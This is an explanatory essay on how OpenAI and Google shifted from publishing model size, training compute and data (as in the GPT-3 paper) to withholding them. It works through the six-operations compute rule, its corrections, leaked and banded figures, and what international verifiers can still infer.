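# How frontier AI developers stopped reporting model size, training compute and data, and what evidence that leaves for verifiers

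## What the GPT-3 paper reported, and why these numbers matter for verification

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train a neural network to do this by having it predict what comes next in an enormous amount of writing and adjusting its internal numbers after each batch of predictions. A few companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, train the most capable models, known as frontier models. A release usually comes with a technical report, a model card or a system card. System cards deal mainly with capabilities, risks and safety tests.

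Developers used to publish more about how they trained their models. In May 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3's size, the amount of computation used to train it and a table of its training text. The GPT-4 report, three years later, gave none of the three, and by 2026 the largest developers publish almost nothing of the kind about their strongest models. Most customers can manage without this information, but its absence is a bigger problem for a verifier, a body that checks, under a law or an international agreement, whether a developer's claims about training are true. Some laws now contain thresholds for training compute.

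GPT-3 is the natural baseline, since OpenAI published most of the numbers a verifier would ask for.

### Size, data and compute

The usual measure of a model's size is its parameter count, the number of values it learns in training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and described seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million. It also reported that GPT-3 had 96 layers, or successive stages of processing, each 12,288 numbers wide.

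Readers can check GPT-3's reported size using its number of layers and its width. GPT-3 is a transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models since. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) showed that a transformer of standard proportions has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, excluding the tables that turn text into numbers. For GPT-3, this gives 12 × 96 × 12,288², or about 173.95 billion. The tables add about 0.62 billion if GPT-3 used the same 50,257-entry vocabulary as the models in the scaling paper. The total is about 174.6 billion, which matches the unrounded figure in Brown and colleagues' appendix.

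Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training tokens are counted with repeats, so a model that goes through a 3-billion-token encyclopedia twice has trained on 6 billion tokens. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion. These came from five sources, and OpenAI sampled some much more heavily than their size would suggest. In the table below, the first three columns of figures come from the paper, and the last is calculated as share × 300 billion ÷ tokens available.

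| Source | Tokens available | Share of training mix | Passes, as stated | Passes, as calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 22% | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 8% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 8% | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 3.4 | 3.0 |

Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages. Brown and colleagues took 41 monthly portions from 2016 to 2019. They filtered the 45 terabytes of compressed text down to 570 gigabytes with a classifier that favoured pages resembling their better sources. WebText2 consists of pages that Reddit users linked to and voted up.

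Rounding explains the small differences between the last two columns, except for WebText2, where 22% of 300 billion tokens is 66 billion, or about three and a half passes through 19 billion. Kaplan and colleagues, who first described WebText2, counted 22.9 billion tokens in it, which would give the reported 2.9 passes. OpenAI may have used that older count, but this is a guess. Readers can find the discrepancy only because OpenAI published the number of passes, which it could have left for others to calculate.

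Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one addition or one multiplication. Brown and colleagues reported that training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in 24 hours at 10^15 operations per second.

### Six operations per parameter per token

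Size, tokens and compute are tied together by a rule of thumb from Kaplan and colleagues:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from the arithmetic done in training. In the forward pass, the model reads a token and makes its prediction. Nearly all the computation is matrix multiplication, which multiplies each parameter by one incoming number and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations per parameter.

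The backward pass works out how to change the parameters so that the prediction would have been better, and it takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth data, derives this for a single layer. The computer first calculates how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which it needs to carry the correction back to the previous layer. This takes two operations per parameter. It then calculates how the error depends on the layer's own parameters, which takes another two. Adding the forward pass's two operations gives a total of six per parameter.

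For GPT-3, the rule gives 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. With the unrounded count of 174.6 billion parameters, it gives 3.14 × 10^23, the published figure.

This agreement is no evidence that the numbers are true. Brown and colleagues calculated their compute figure by multiplying the same quantities together, as the table in their appendix shows column by column, and did not measure it on the machines. Only two of the three headline numbers for GPT-3 are therefore independent.

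T5, a Google model from 2019, is a better test because it has both a calculated figure and one based on hardware data. Brown and colleagues calculated 3.30 × 10^22 FLOP for its 11-billion-parameter version. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, most of them at Google, used the measured speed of the chips, the number of chips (512) and the training time (20 days) to get 4.05 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 23% more. This is a respectable result for a one-line rule, but a verifier would have to allow for a gap of that size before accusing anyone.

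### Where the rule needs correcting

Some of the gap between calculation and hardware comes from work the rule ignores, such as attention, the operation by which a transformer compares each token with earlier ones. Brown and colleagues left attention out because it usually made up less than 10% of total compute in the models they looked at. By the scaling paper's formula, it adds only about 1.4% for GPT-3, which read 2,048 tokens at a time. But the compute attention needs per token grows with the length of text the model reads at once. A model of GPT-3's shape trained on stretches of about 147,000 tokens would use as much compute for attention as for everything the rule counts.

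Storing every intermediate result of the forward pass takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard the results and recompute them during the backward pass. This adds a second forward pass, which raises the factor from 6 to 8, as in the accounting in *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism* (2021). It also complicates verification, because a developer's honest declaration can differ from an accurate measurement of what the chips did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator who declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25.

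Mixture-of-experts models need a bigger correction. These models contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Compute estimates should therefore use the active parameters, meaning those used for any one token. Google's Switch Transformer had 1,500 billion parameters, more than eight times as many as GPT-3, but only 0.1% of them were active for each token. Patterson and colleagues put its training compute at 8.22 × 10^22 FLOP, about a quarter of GPT-3's. Using the total parameter count in the rule would overestimate compute a thousandfold. A verifier can therefore learn rather little about compute from a parameter count unless the developer says whether it is total or active. The GPT-3 appendix already had a column for the active fraction, which is 1 for GPT-3.

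The plain rule instead gives too low a figure for some newer designs, which run each token through the same block several times and so use every parameter in the block more than once. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) starts from the usual two-plus-four convention and then counts each forward and backward loop separately.

Reinforcement learning may be the hardest case, because there the number of training tokens itself becomes ambiguous. GPT-3 had only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow pretraining with a stage in which the model writes its own attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Writing an attempt needs forward passes only, at two operations per parameter per token. Learning from it costs the usual six. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) has a formula with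 separate terms for the two:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens trained on + 2 × parameters × tokens generated

(A third term applies when a second model acts as teacher and scores the text.) If a developer generates four tokens for every one it trains on, training takes 6 + (4 × 2) = 14 operations per parameter per trained token, and a verifier who assumed six would miss more than half of the compute. Researchers also count compute differently. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) uses 6 × parameters × tokens processed, summed over the training steps, with no separate term for generation. Two developers could therefore honestly report different compute for identical runs.

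The rule works well for a model like GPT-3, which uses every parameter once for each token and had no training after pretraining. For a 2026 frontier model, a verifier would want to know the number of active parameters, the length of the training texts, the number of tokens generated as well as trained on, and what the developer counted.

### What OpenAI left out

People now cite the GPT-3 paper as a model of openness, and by later standards it was. It had large holes all the same.

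The largest gap concerns the books. Brown and colleagues described Books1 and Books2 as "two internet-based books corpora" and gave their sizes but not their source. Together they made up 16% of the training mix, or about 48 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. Outsiders learned the source through a lawsuit. In a letter to a New York court in August 2025, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that it had trained models up to GPT-3.5 on books from Library Genesis, an online collection of pirated books, and that it had removed the two datasets from its systems in July 2022. The company maintains that the training was fair use. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI's proposed reply reveals more on Books 1 2 datasets* (2025), a post on a site that follows AI copyright cases, includes a timeline that begins with an OpenAI employee downloading the books in 2018.

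Seven years passed between the download and the letter, and the evidence was nearly lost in that time. In March 2024 OpenAI's lawyer wrote that the company had not yet found copies of either dataset. It later recovered them and gave them to the plaintiffs. Readers could learn almost nothing about what was in the data from a name and a token count in a table, and by the time a court asked, the developer had to search for it.

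OpenAI also did not publish the training time or the number of chips. It said only that it had used Nvidia V100 processors on a cluster supplied by Microsoft. *Carbontracker* (2020), a paper about a tool for tracking the energy use of training, estimated the chip time from the published compute. It assumed that each chip ran at its full rated speed of 130 trillion operations per second, and got the equivalent of 310 chips running for 90 days. OpenAI privately told Patterson and colleagues that the actual speed was 24.6 trillion, so training took more than five times as much chip time as *Carbontracker* had estimated.

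Their paper is also the source of the often-repeated claim that GPT-3 took 14.8 days to train. They got that number by dividing the 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP by the private speed figure and by 10,000 chips, a count suggested by an Nvidia press release. They disclosed this and noted that 1,000 chips for 20 weeks would have suited their purpose equally well. A verifier can't use the 14.8 days to confirm the compute figure, because it was calculated from that figure.

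Finally, OpenAI kept the model's weights (its parameters) private. In June 2020 it began to offer GPT-3 through an API, which lets customers send text to a model on OpenAI's computers and get text back (OpenAI, 2020). OpenAI gave three reasons for not releasing the models: sales would pay for its research, few others could afford to run models so large, and it could cut off people who misused them.

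### Disclosure, declaration and forensic evidence

Everything OpenAI reported in the GPT-3 paper was disclosure, meaning information about a model that its developer makes public. A declaration is a statement about a model or training run made to a regulator or verifier, often in confidence. The same number can be either, depending on who receives it, and a company that has stopped disclosing its training compute may still have to declare it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "declared" simply to mean self-reported. Disclosures and declarations both rest on the developer's word, so a verifier has to check them.

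Forensic evidence is what can be inferred about training from the finished model or its behaviour, without relying on the developer's word. In an early example, EleutherAI, a group of independent researchers, estimated the sizes of four GPT-3 models that OpenAI sold through its API as Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. OpenAI did not at first give their sizes, so the researchers ran the models through standard language tests and compared the scores with those in the GPT-3 paper. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, Curie scored 68.5%, against the paper's 67.4% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, and Davinci scored 78.1%, against 78.9% for the full GPT-3. The researchers concluded that the four models had about 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters respectively, but called the evidence suggestive rather than ironclad. OpenAI (2020) had already said in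 September 2020 that the most powerful model behind the API had 175 billion parameters.

The method worked because OpenAI had published scores for eight models of known size. Those models served as a calibration set, meaning known cases for testing an estimation method. Forensic evidence of this kind depends on earlier disclosure, and it weakens as the known models age and new ones stop resembling them.

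How much forensic evidence a verifier can collect depends on access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and count its parameters, but the file does not reliably record how many tokens or operations were used to train it. Outsiders can query an API-only model, such as GPT-3, and study its answers. They cannot examine an internal model, which its developer uses but has not released, so a verifier has only declarations and any records or measurements from the developer's data centres.

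### Why a verifier wants all three numbers

The rule relates parameters, training tokens and compute, so any two can be used to calculate the third. If a developer reports 175 billion parameters and 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, it must have trained on about 300 billion tokens. A developer that wants to hide its training therefore has reason to withhold at least two of these numbers.

The third number is useful for verification because it can be checked against the other two. Suppose a developer declares a model with 175 billion parameters, all of them active, and 150 billion training tokens. The rule gives 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. If the data centre's records show 10,000 chips working at 24.6 trillion operations per second for 14.8 days, the chips performed about 3.1 × 10^23 operations, and the declared figures account for only about half of them. The model might be larger than declared, the developer might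 have used twice the data, or the chips might have trained a second, undeclared model. The verifier can't tell which from these figures alone, but can ask the developer to explain the discrepancy, and the explanation must also be consistent with the numbers.

The corrections to the rule limit how small a lie this check can catch. Recomputation is the clearest case, because recomputing everything raises the operations per parameter per token from 6 to 8. A developer that recomputes nothing but claims to recompute everything can train on a third more tokens than it declares, and the totals will still match. To detect this, a verifier would have to inspect the training code or rerun part of the training.

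A developer could also lie consistently. If it halved both its reported tokens and its reported compute, the arithmetic would still work, so the agreement among the GPT-3 figures does not show that they are true. Agreement is good evidence only when at least one of the three figures comes from a source other than the developer. That source could be a count of the parameters in a file, or power meters in the data centre, which Baker and colleagues propose using to estimate how much computing the chips have done. They treat undeclared training as a separate problem, because an undeclared run has no reported figures to compare. The verifier then has to account for the use of every large data centre it knows of and look for any others.

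## OpenAI since GPT-4: size, compute and data withheld

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives scores for the American bar exam, 15 Advanced Placement subjects and three levels of sommelier theory, but no parameter count, training compute or table of training data.

In a single sentence, OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons for withholding the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction, training method and similar details.

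OpenAI still gave a rough outline of GPT-4, a transformer that accepts text and images. The company pretrained the model on public data, such as internet text, and on data licensed from other companies, then refined it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide further training.

OpenAI came closest to a compute figure in a chart of the model's loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It fitted a curve to the losses of much smaller models:

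loss = a × C^b + c

Here C is training compute and b is negative, so the loss falls towards a floor, c, as compute grows. The fitted curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately from runs that used a tiny fraction of its compute. But OpenAI scaled the horizontal axis so that GPT-4's compute equals 1. If training GPT-4 took G operations, a reader can recover only the product a × G^b from the chart, not the two factors separately, so the chart is consistent with any value of G.

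OpenAI also said in the report that it planned to share further technical details with "additional third parties", who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Their role would have been to advise on what to publish, not to check whether OpenAI's claims were true. OpenAI didn't name them or set a date, and it does not seem to have published who received such details, if anyone did, or what they advised. It did let some academic and research institutions use its systems, but using a model doesn't reveal its size.

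### Competition first, safety later

The day after the release, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the decision in an interview with Vincent for The Verge, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*. He called both reasons, competition and safety, self-evident. He said GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to build and that many other companies wanted to build the same thing. Safety, he said, was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but he expected that to change as models became more capable of causing harm.

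Sutskever repeated the point at Stanford in April 2023. In the recording, Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), the interviewer asked whether OpenAI had closed its research because of safety or because it needed money from Microsoft and others. Sutskever answered that models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the reason, and that the field was in a competitive phase. So by its chief scientist's account, the safety reason OpenAI gave mostly concerned future models.

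Sutskever's safety argument was also about releasing models, not about publishing the numbers OpenAI withheld. At Stanford he imagined an AI so powerful that a user could tell it to set up a biological research laboratory, and it would do the paperwork, rent the space and hire the technicians. He argued that nobody should release such a model for anyone to download. That may well be right, but a person would need the model itself to do any of this, and knowing how many parameters it has would not help. Sutskever, like most people in the 2023 debate, spoke as though the same argument covered both releasing a model and describing one.

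### What the critics wanted to know

Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI, a data-analysis company, complained that OpenAI's 98-page GPT-4 report disclosed nothing about the contents of the training set. He argued that people need to know what went into a model to judge where it will fail, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that had never been trained in snow.

The GPT-4 report did disclose a little about the training data in its notes on testing. OpenAI had included part of the training portion of GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in GPT-4's pretraining data. Parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, had got in by accident, so OpenAI dropped that test from its results. A minority of the exam questions used to test GPT-4 were also in its training data. OpenAI reran each exam without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

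These admissions are to OpenAI's credit, and they also support Schmidt's case better than his car example does. A model that has trained on a test can score well without having the skill the test is meant to measure. Only OpenAI had the data needed to check for overlap between the training data and the tests, so readers had to take both the scores and the corrections on trust.

William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, accepted that a company had every right to withhold such details but called it a bad precedent. He asked how outside researchers were supposed to suggest fixes when the model went wrong. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but objected to individual companies making this decision. She wanted independent third parties to have a bigger role in it.

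Vincent also raised the risk of copyright lawsuits, a reason OpenAI had not given. Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld the data for much the same reason as the parameter count. He did not answer when asked whether the company could rule out pirated material. By then, OpenAI had deleted the pirated books it had used for earlier models. This does not prove that fear of lawsuits shaped the GPT-4 report, but publishing a full data table for the earlier models would have carried a legal risk, separate from the risk of rivals copying a technique.

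### What a rival or a misuser would gain

OpenAI offered its two reasons for the whole list at once. They look quite different when applied to one item at a time.

A rival would learn mainly about OpenAI's costs from a parameter count. The cost of generating a token depends on the number of active parameters, so a rival who knew that number could estimate what OpenAI spends on serving a customer and, from the price list, how much it earns. This gives OpenAI a decent commercial reason to withhold the number. Knowing it would not bring the rival much closer to building GPT-4, if Sutskever was right about how much work that took. The number is nearly useless for misuse, because a fraudster who uses GPT-4 through the API gets the same answers whether or not they know how many parameters it has.

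The compute total is more useful to competitors because they can use it to decide how much to spend. A company planning a large training run would like to know how many operations it took to reach the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, and it could compare OpenAI's efficiency with its own. The safety argument also has some force here, since a hostile government could use the figure to decide how many chips to buy. Few others could afford enough chips to act on it. OpenAI had also just told everyone that developers can use small training runs to predict the loss of one with thousands of times more compute, which is arguably more helpful to a newcomer than the total.

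The competitive argument is strongest for data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of public datasets and training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12.0 times more compute-efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times more compute-efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about 30,000 times less than GPT-3, so the exact ratio may not hold for frontier models. Still, the result suggests that a rival would learn more from how OpenAI collects and filters text than from its network design.

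A short table of sources gives away much less than those methods. GPT-3's table had five rows, and a rival who read it would still have had to gather, clean and test the text. Sutskever's remark that data is technology is a persuasive reason to withhold the methods, but a much weaker reason to withhold such a table, which would have answered part of Schmidt's complaint. A detailed list might help someone with bad intentions, who could plant text on the websites OpenAI collects in the hope of influencing the next model. That is a reason to leave out the addresses, but hardly a reason to leave out the proportions of books, code and web pages.

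Commercial secrets also lose value with age. By late 2026 OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6, and a rival could have gained little from learning GPT-4's training compute. Yet when OpenAI published the losses of its models that November, including GPT-4's, it left out the compute. Competition and safety don't explain that omission very well, and neither would justify refusing the figures to a verifier who is bound to keep them confidential. OpenAI had already accepted the possibility of such confidential sharing in its promise about third parties.

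### From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6

OpenAI published many documents about its later releases. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026), a review of the company's papers, system cards, model pages and release notes, found that OpenAI shared less detail for research while people used the newer models for more real-world work. GPT-3 and GPT-4 have research reports. GPT-4o and GPT-5 have system cards mostly about safety and deployment, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have pages that tell customers what the models can do.

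OpenAI still publishes the exact figures that customers need. Its page for GPT-4.1 lists a context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, of 1,047,576 tokens and a longest answer of 32,768 tokens. Programmers have to know these limits to build products on the model. OpenAI doesn't give the number of training tokens, which programmers can manage without.

In the GPT-4.5 system card, from February 2025, OpenAI called the model its largest yet but gave no figure for its size. The card lists the training data as public data, data from partners and datasets made in-house. The GPT-5 card, from that August, similarly lists public internet text, data from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. A reader could have guessed most of both lists, and neither card gives token counts or the share of data from each source.

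GPT-5 also made parameter count harder to define. OpenAI described it as a system with a fast model, a slower model for harder questions and a router that chooses between them, so a verifier would have to ask about each model separately. Afridi and colleagues observe that the product and the model have become hard to tell apart, and they declined to use unverified sources to supply the missing information. Others have tried to estimate GPT-5's size and compute from outside the company.

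With the GPT-6 generation, OpenAI published a new kind of training figure, the model's pretraining loss. Its chart covers models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, plus one internal model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, praised the chart as rare transparency but asked for a version with training FLOP instead of dates on the horizontal axis.

### The gpt-oss models

OpenAI made one exception in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, with a model card that includes several of the kinds of details it had withheld about GPT-4. Both are mixture-of-experts models. The larger has about 117 billion parameters, with 5.1 billion active, and the smaller has about 21 billion, with 3.6 billion active. According to the card, training the larger model took 2.1 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, and training the smaller took almost ten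 times fewer.

Readers could have worked out the sizes from the files anyway, but not the chip-hours, which also put an upper limit on compute. An H100 is rated at about 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 2.1 million hours could yield at most 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Chips in large training runs commonly reach a fifth to two-fifths of their rated speed, which would put the total between about 1.5 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP. This estimate is useful, but its upper end is twice its lower end, and OpenAI could have published a single figure instead.

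The card discloses hardly more about training data than those for the closed models. It describes trillions of tokens of text, with an emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge. The chip-hours aren't enough to narrow "trillions" to a single figure. The six-operations rule would imply between 50 and 100 trillion tokens if all the compute had gone into pretraining, and fewer if some of it went into reinforcement learning.

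The release counts against the argument that safety requires withholding numbers. OpenAI judged that it could safely release two complete models, which are far more useful to a misuser than any description of them. These were weaker than its best models, so it could consistently keep the best ones closed. But the danger OpenAI had to consider came from releasing the weights, and disclosing the chip-hours added nothing to it. OpenAI still kept the dataset private, which fits commercial and legal motives better than a fear of misuse.

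### The pretraining-loss record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026, disclosed OpenAI's internal measurements of pretraining loss. Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, wanted developers to agree on limits, based partly on this measure, that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He conceded that publishing the measurements gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

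In 2023 OpenAI had cited both competition and safety as reasons to withhold information. Pachocki now gave safety as the reason to publish this loss figure, despite the competitive disadvantage. Sutskever had predicted that safety would become the obvious argument for closure as capabilities grew. Pachocki did not directly contradict him, because Sutskever was talking mainly about releasing models, and a loss figure does not give anyone a model to misuse.

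Before each token in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^−0.99, or about 37%.

OpenAI measured this on code from its internal software, as it had for the chart in the GPT-4 report. In the table below, the losses for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the recent model come from KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The other losses and the capability scores come from Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). The scores are from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The percentages are calculated from the losses.

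| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 41% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.90 | 41% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.90 | 41% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.88 | 42% | 137 |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | |

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed the record two days later. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, leaving out the internal one. The first line falls by about 0.022 a year from 2022, and the second falls by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times faster. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

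The slow early line averages over uneven progress. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, a drop that would take more than three and a half years at the line's rate. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, had scarcely a better loss. From GPT-4 to the recent model at 0.76, the average decline is about 0.04 a year. The 2026 improvement is large by any of these measures, but part of the sevenfold ratio comes from comparing it with a period when loss barely changed.

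A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may have contributed to the standstill. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and the same blog warns that the record may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer cut the code into 5% fewer tokens, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have the same total loss spread over fewer tokens, and its loss per token would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96. That rise would offset two years of progress at the early rate. The 5% is only an illustration, and OpenAI may have made the correction. Outsiders cannot check, because they don't have the code on which OpenAI measured the losses.

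METR could not calculate how much compute went into any of the models. A loss can fall because the developer spent more compute or because it used the same compute better, through cleaner data or a better design. If e stands for efficiency, the formula from the GPT-4 report becomes:

loss = a × (e × C)^b + c

Even someone who knew a, b and c could recover only the product e × C. Patel and Han measured small-scale gains of 12.0 times from data and 3.7 times from models, which multiply to about 44 times. If efficiency can change that much in six years, a verifier can infer very little about compute from a loss figure alone, and even less about the number of parameters or training tokens, since a developer can divide the same compute between them in many ways.

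This gap became the main issue in the argument over what the acceleration meant. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, attributes the steep line to OpenAI catching up. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used the larger computers it already had. A reader who suspects that AI had begun to speed up AI research would see the same points as an early sign of it. Knowing the training compute for each model would help considerably in deciding between these explanations. If compute jumped in 2026, catching up explains much of the fall, but if it didn't, the efficiency gain was real and needs an explanation. gw's account seems simpler for now, but it rests on remarks by OpenAI staff and industry reports.

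The record also omits whatever happens after pretraining. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss, but their capability scores range from 127 to 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling paper, made this his main objection to a limit based on loss alone. According to Faisal, he argues that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. METR's researchers found no break in the capability indexes corresponding to the break in loss. Techkoll reports their tentative explanation that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, an ability that can raise test scores with almost no change in loss.

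The near-identical losses are a small piece of evidence that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 came from the same pretraining run or very similar ones, and that OpenAI's larger pretraining effort happened later. A verifier could compare this with a developer's declared runs and ask about any that don't fit. But equal loss does not prove equal size or compute, and OpenAI measured the losses itself on its own private code. To check them, a verifier would need that code or an agreed substitute, and access to the base models from before reinforcement learning.

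## Google, Anthropic and xAI: what each reports and the reasons given

Google stopped giving the size of its best models about two months after OpenAI published the GPT-4 report. A year earlier, it had been roughly as open as OpenAI was with GPT-3. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists PaLM, Google's leading language model that year, with 540 billion parameters, 780 billion training tokens and 2.53 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, about eight times GPT-3's. The compute figure was probably calculated from the parameter and token counts, since the six-operations rule gives exactly the same number.

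Google launched PaLM 2 in May 2023. TechCrunch noted at the time that Google, like OpenAI, gave few training details and no parameter count. On its own page, Google said only that the model was smaller than PaLM because of "compute-optimal scaling", which means increasing model size and training data in proportion. That month CNBC reported, from internal documents, that PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters. A Google spokesperson declined to comment. CNBC also reported that the model was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, according to Computing's *Google's new AI training data fivefold larger than predecessors*.

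The leaked numbers are plausible because they fit Google's statements that PaLM 2 is smaller than PaLM and was trained on more tokens per parameter. They imply a ratio of 10.6 tokens per parameter, up from 1.4 for PaLM. If the numbers are right, training took 6 × 340 billion parameters × 3.6 trillion tokens = 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three times as much as PaLM.

### The Gemini reports

*Gemini* (2023), the report on Google's next family of models, describes three sizes: Ultra, Pro and Nano. Google gave parameter counts only for the two versions of Nano (1.8 billion and 3.25 billion), which run on users' devices. App developers need to know whether a model will fit in a phone's memory. OpenAI publishes context windows for a similar reason. Google said it trained the larger models on its own tensor processing units (TPUs) and listed the general kinds of training data, such as web documents,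 books and code.

The report also contains a hint about the number of tokens. Google chose it for the largest models by following a 2022 method from Hoffmann and colleagues. Chinchilla, the model they trained to demonstrate the method, had 70 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion training tokens, or about 19 tokens per parameter. If a developer fixes that ratio at r, and all parameters are active, the six-operations rule becomes:

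compute ≈ 6 × r × parameters²

Anyone who learned Gemini Ultra's compute could then have estimated its size by taking a square root. The estimate depends little on r, since using PaLM 2's leaked ratio of 10.6 instead of 19 raises it by only about a third. Rivals could therefore have used the compute figure alone to work out roughly how large Ultra was and how much data it was trained on, so Google had more reason to withhold the figure than it might seem.

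Google also reported a result showing that a small amount of extra training can make test scores a misleading guide to a model's size. EleutherAI had matched GPT-3's versions to their sizes partly by their scores on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible endings. Google found that a hundred extra training steps on web extracts related to HellaSwag's training set were enough to raise Gemini Ultra's score to 96.0%, above the 92.3% it measured for GPT-4.

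*Gemini 2.5* (2025), by Google's Gemini Team, gives more detail about hardware. The models are mixtures of experts, and Google trained them on "multiple" pods of 8,960 TPUv5p chips in several data centres. It did not give the number of pods or the training time. Google rates a TPUv5p at about 459 trillion operations per second. The report is consistent with two pods running at two-fifths of that speed for 30 days, which would perform 8.5 × 10^24 operations, and with six pods running at the same speed for 100 days, which would perform ten times as many.

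Some of the other numbers are surprisingly exact. The chips were computing for 93.4% of the run, and about 4.5% of the steps they computed were repeats, because engineers had rolled the training back or replayed part of it to find a fault. The second number could help a verifier, since it shows how much an honest count of useful training can differ from a count of all the computation the chips did. It also suggests that Google keeps detailed records of its training runs and could produce a compute total without much trouble. The report says that Google had increased the compute used for reinforcement learning, but not by how much.

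According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Google also published the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 after a long delay, and British lawmakers raised this with the company because it had publicly committed to releasing such documents. The complaint was fair, but Google could have published both documents on the day of release and kept its promise without giving a parameter count.

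Google has since continued to publish model cards regularly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists one for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on 13 October 2026. Google DeepMind said in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that it had included more essential information than in earlier cards and hoped that more detail about the training dataset would help developers.

Google has also published a rough token count for Gemini 3 Pro, because EU law now requires developers to summarize their training data and choose one of three size bands. Maynard compared 11 of these summaries in July 2026 in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* and found that Google had chosen the top band, more than 10 trillion text tokens. That is at least 12.8 times PaLM's total, but the band has no upper limit. Google answered only three of the six questions about the kinds of sources it had used.

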